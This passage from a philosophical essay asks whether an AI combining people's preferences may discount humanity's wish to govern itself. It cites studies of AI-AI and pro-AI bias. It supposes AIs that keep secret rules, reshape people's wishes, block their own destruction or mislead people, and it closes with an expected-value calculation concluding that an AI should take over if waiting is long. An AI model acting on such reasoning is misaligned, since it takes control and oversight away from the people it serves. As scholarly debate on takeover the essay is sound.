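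The argument still allows the wish to be judged. If a king wishes that nobody else ever assess his powers, a parliament acts against his wish just by assessing them, whatever it concludes. Parliament may still be right to do it, because the king's powers affect everybody else. The wish of the eighty also affects others, since the twenty have to live in the future that people make. But an AI that weighs the wish should at least count the harm that weighing it does.

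### Rules that people choose

Any AI that combines people's preferences must follow some rule, even if the rule is to count every wish in full. If applying any such rule wronged people, no AI could rightly combine their preferences. The obvious remedy is for people to choose the rule. If they vote that the AI should correct false forecasts, it follows their instructions when it does so, just as Odysseus's sailors followed his orders when they kept him tied to the mast.

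However, the vote needs a rule for which votes to count. If the AI removes the votes that it attributes to pride, it is again deciding the matter itself. If it counts them all, the eighty can reject any filter they dislike, and the wish has its full effect. The regress ends only with a vote that nobody filters. The twenty can complain that they never agreed to let a majority choose, but people can make the same complaint about almost any constitution.

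The AI also keeps a lot of discretion after people approve a rule. In the example, who governs depends on whether it attributes 6 units of each person's wish to pride or only 3, and somebody who voted to leave pride out hasn't voted for either figure. People would have to be able to check the estimate and withdraw the rule if they didn't believe it. Chin and colleagues similarly hold that anyone in control must be able to keep resetting their goals. A generation that ratified a filter permanently would be exercising human authorship, but it would prevent later generations from doing the same.

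### Rules that people don't know about

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick suggested that enlightened rulers might govern by utilitarian principles unknown to the people they ruled. Critics call this "government house utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, which also contains *Laundering preferences*, Goodin borrows the name for his own view that utilitarianism suits public officials better than private individuals. He finds the secrecy unwelcome, but says that as a utilitarian he can't rule it out before calculating its consequences.

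His case against it is largely practical. Officials know how a policy affects people on average, but not how it will affect each person. They know, for example, that seat belts save more people than they trap in burning cars, but not whom they will trap. They therefore have to govern by general rules, which people soon work out from how officials have acted. People also benefit from knowing the rules, because they can plan around them and follow them without much policing. Goodin argues against secret exceptions because, even if one secret is safe, the practice of keeping secrets is hard to hide, and its discovery would stop people from relying on any of the rules.

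Suppose that an exception to the rule would bring a benefit of 10 and that its discovery would cause a loss of 1,000. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 20 and the official should keep to the rule. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is 5 and the official should make the exception. Goodin admits that his argument gives no ironclad guarantee, and it is weaker still against a capable AI, which might know enough about individuals to treat each one differently and might be far better than a government at keeping secrets.

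An AI that aimed at happiness could also argue that a secret filter would disappoint nobody. An AI that aims to satisfy preferences can't use this argument, because the eighty want humans to decide, not just to believe that they have.

### Letting public argument change the wish

An AI could tell people why it thinks they are partly mistaken and let them argue about it, instead of filtering out their wish. Elster's *The Market and the Forum* gives a general reason for settling such questions by argument. Nobody else need approve of a shopper's reasons when his choice affects only him, but a citizen's choice affects others, who may object if it comes from spite or from resignation to what is available. Elster expects people who favor adding up preferences as they stand to reply that the only alternative is censorship, which people who want power would abuse. Goodin had answered that people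 can acceptably censor themselves. Elster considers another answer, associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that public discussion should change people's preferences until they agree.

If a neighbour shows a woman that her forecast about AI rule is false and she gives up the forecast, she has corrected her own wish, and nobody has discounted it. Whatever remains of the wish deserves full weight.

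Elster sympathises with this approach but raises seven objections to it. One is that discussion has to stop at some point, usually before everyone agrees, so it can supplement adding up preferences but can't replace it. Another is that participants would come disproportionately from privileged groups. Unanimity might also come from conformity, so Elster would have more confidence in a democratic decision if a minority had voted against it.

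He also warns that groups can reinforce a shared bias, whereas the separate errors of individuals may partly cancel out. Suppose that a hundred people estimate how much better an AI would govern, and that each is typically wrong by 10 units in one direction or the other. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by about

10 / √100 = 1

unit. If discussion leads them all to adopt the most persuasive speaker's estimate, they will typically be wrong by 10. The most persuasive speaker might well be the AI. Elster thinks discussion needs institutions to protect it from such failures, but fears that those institutions could easily bring back domination. An AI that moderated the debate and decided which arguments were fair would be an example.

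An AI might also let citizens debate in an assembly for their own good while making the decisions itself. Elster's remarks on the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, suggest this wouldn't work. The campaign gave them self-respect, but only because they were seriously trying to win and thought they might. Citizens who found out that their assembly decided nothing could hardly gain self-respect from attending it.

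### Is an AI a neutral judge?

An AI that discounts people's favouritism towards humans shouldn't have a favouritism of its own. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested whether language models favour text written by language models. They collected advertisements for 109 products and the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new versions. Eight models then compared the human and machine versions, in both orders, and recommended one product or paper. The table shows how often some of the models chose GPT-4's version, with a range where two ways of generating the advertisements gave different results.

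| Judge | GPT-4's advertisement | GPT-4's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87–88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89–90% | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79–89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53–56% | 52% |
| Human research assistants | 28% | 60% |

The research assistants didn't know who had written what, so their choices help show whether the machine text was better. The assistants usually preferred the human advertisements, and Laurito and colleagues conclude that the models discriminate against human sellers. They don't conclude this about the abstracts, since people also preferred GPT-4's. They call the human comparison preliminary because it was small and didn't involve real customers, and they acknowledge that the models may just be better shoppers than people.

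The models may favour machine text more than these figures suggest. GPT-4 picked whichever advertisement came first about 75 per cent of the time, and such a habit hides other preferences. If a model takes the first item 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks machine text nine times in ten, it will pick machine text in only

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

of all cases.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines which models chose which models' writing in the *AI-AI Bias* experiment and reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own, so the experiment doesn't show that models favour themselves. But a taste that models share makes it hard to catch one model's bias by consulting others, because they would repeat the error.

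Models also seem to overrate AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for advice about investments, studies, careers and start-ups. Most of the recommendation lists included AI, usually in first place. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes awarded, by about 28 per cent more than for matched computing programmes.

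None of these experiments was about whether an AI should govern, and the models that Laurito and colleagues tested are now old. Models may rate AI highly only because AI is rated highly in their training text. But even a small error could matter if an AI were forecasting its own performance. In the example, an AI that overrated its own future by 3 units per person would reach the wrong verdict, and a 10 per cent overestimate, like the one in the salaries, would be about 6 units.

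People aren't neutral about whether humanity should author its own future either. In an ordinary dispute we could ask an outsider to judge, but here every available judge is a human or an AI trained by humans. An AI's bias may be easier to measure, since researchers can change one word and ask the same question a thousand times. That is a good reason to let people test an AI's judgements about humanity's wish before relying on them, and people would still make the final judgement.

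### Changing the wish instead of discounting it

An AI could count every wish in full and still defeat the wish for human authorship by changing it. As Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out, we can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. A theory that cares only about the amount of satisfaction has no reason to favour either method. Suppose that the AI could make the eighty as keen on AI rule as they now are on human authorship. The AI-made future would then be worth

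100 × 70 + 80 × 20 = 8,600

compared with 7,600 for the human-made future that they want now. An AI that maximised the sum without filtering anything would therefore change their minds and take over.

Zinke thinks that changing preferences is sometimes right. If a girl with a terrible voice dreams of becoming a pop star, her parents may be right to interest her in painting. But Zinke also imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all its users' unsatisfied preferences and makes them long for whatever is already the case, such as the Amazon having an even number of fish. Wanting to be left alone doesn't protect them, because the machine changes that preference first.

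To avoid this result, Zinke suggests that we should satisfy the preferences people already have and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this principle, since its appeal seems to come from valuing autonomy. The principle might not protect the eighty anyway. One of her examples of an impossible case is a couple who can afford only one honeymoon, but one wants the sea and the other the mountains. If only one future can happen, the eighty and the twenty are in the same position, and the principle doesn't determine whose preference the AI should change.

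Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, notes that shaping what people want is one way of exercising power over them. It is also harder to resist than discounting what they want. People can still protest if an AI discounts their wish, but if it has changed their wish, they will sincerely say they are content, and an official who looked for gratitude, as Goodin did, would find it.

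### Protecting authorship outside the sum

Someone who distrusts every way of weighing the wish can protect human authorship with an output filter, such as a right of self-government or a rule that no AI may bring about a future in which humans no longer make the main decisions. The origin of the wish wouldn't matter, just as election officials hand out ballots without asking why people want to vote.

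The right would need careful definition, because a right against harm and oppression might allow what the eighty want to prevent. Bales distinguishes three ways in which powerful AI systems could disempower people. They could dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to build good lives, or disenfranchise humanity by taking away its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The AI in the example wouldn't incapacitate anyone, because it makes people healthier and richer. It would disenfranchise all of them, though whether it would also dominate them is debatable, since the legitimacy of its power may depend partly on whether it responds to their interests.

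Even a right against disenfranchisement could protect too little. By Bales's definition, humanity keeps its influence even if a single human dictator decides everything on a whim. Bales doesn't claim that every kind of disempowerment is bad, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. So the eighty would have to specify how many humans must share in the decisions.

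They would also have to settle who can waive the right. If each person holds it separately, one objector can keep the AI from governing, however many people want it to. If humanity holds it collectively, a majority can give it up for everyone else, including people not yet born.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose making human power an AI's objective. Their AI estimates how well each person could attain each of the many goals they might have, without trying to learn which goals they actually have. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so a choice among eight goals gives 3 bits. Because the AI ignores people's actual wishes, it doesn't need to judge whether any of them are biased.

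The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that gives most weight to people who have little. A parameter ξ determines how much. If everyone has 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for taking away one person's only bit, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ at 3, this protects her against gains to 7 others. Protecting her against gains to everyone else on Earth takes a ξ of about 33. As with the discounts on hatred, any fixed ξ fails if enough people stand to gain, but a designer who knows the population size can set ξ high enough.

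Heitzig and Potham mainly study an AI whose goal is human power. They mention that a designer could instead make human power a constraint on an AI with another aim, for example by requiring that human power never fall below its starting level, though they warn that this may be impossible to satisfy. An AI that added up preferences under such a constraint would still have to leave people their power, even if it concluded that their wish to author their own future was mostly pride.

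However, their measure protects individual freedom better than it protects self-government. Suppose that a country votes on whether to build a dam. Heitzig and Potham calculate each person's chances by averaging over all the goals that other people might have, so in a large electorate Lena has roughly an even chance of getting what she wants, whichever side she is on. With the setting that they consider most natural, each goal adds the square of its chance to the total from which they calculate her power. Ignoring delays, the two possible goals add

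0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5

if the country votes, and

1² + 0² = 1

if the AI always builds dams without asking. By this measure, Lena has more power when the AI decides, because the result is certain. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could measure the power of groups as well. If the electorate decides, it can bring about either result for certain, which adds 1² + 1² = 2, compared with 1 if the AI decides. An AI that protected human authorship would need this collective measure.

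Some of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham predict would also trouble people who want humanity to author its own future. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI would usually let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose the power its help gives them. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable. But people who can't get rid of the AI have lost the power to make one of the most important decisions about their future.

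### What the protection could cost

There is no limit to how much people can lose under an absolute right. Once the AI has removed pride and false forecasts, human control leaves the hundred people 200 units worse off on balance. If the AI could make each of them 100 units better off instead of 10, they would be 9,200 units worse off under human control. If the whole wish turned out to be bias, nothing would offset the loss, and some of it would fall on people who never shared the wish, such as the man with the fatal disease.

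Goodin criticizes people who put their principles above other people's lives. In an example from Bernard Williams, Jim can save nineteen captives from execution by killing one captive himself. Following Brian Barry, Goodin says that if he were one of the nineteen, he wouldn't think much of a "moral dandy" who talked about his integrity while people died. He is equally critical of people who say their claret club is so much a part of them that they couldn't bear to give it up, even to provide others with necessities. He thinks this shows a weak capacity for morality and gives them no special claim. The dying man could make the same criticism of the eighty. They could answer that self-government, unlike a wine club, gives him a say too, but that say is little use to him if he dies.

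Goodin also offers a utilitarian route to some protection. He argues that officials who choose general rules for the long run will mostly arrive at the rights that other philosophers defend. If they punished innocent people whenever it seemed useful, for example, people would have less reason to obey the law. A rule against an AI takeover might be justified in the same way if the AI could be wrong about the wish and the takeover would be permanent. Suppose that the AI is 90 per cent sure that the whole wish is bias. If it is right, human control wastes 1,000 units a year. If it is wrong, AI rule wastes 600. Over fifty years, the expected cost of taking over now is

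0.1 × 600 × 50 = 3,000

while each year of waiting has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. If another year of study would settle the question, the AI should wait. If it would take four years, waiting would cost 3,600 and the AI should take over now. This reasoning therefore protects human authorship only while the AI is unsure and can expect an answer soon.

The eighty want firmer protection than that, but they might accept a right that gives way in extreme cases, for instance when only AI rule could prevent millions of deaths. Somebody would then have to judge when a case was extreme enough. If the AI judged, it could lift the restriction on itself by overestimating the deaths its rule would prevent. If people judged, they would sometimes wrongly refuse help, and others would die as a result.
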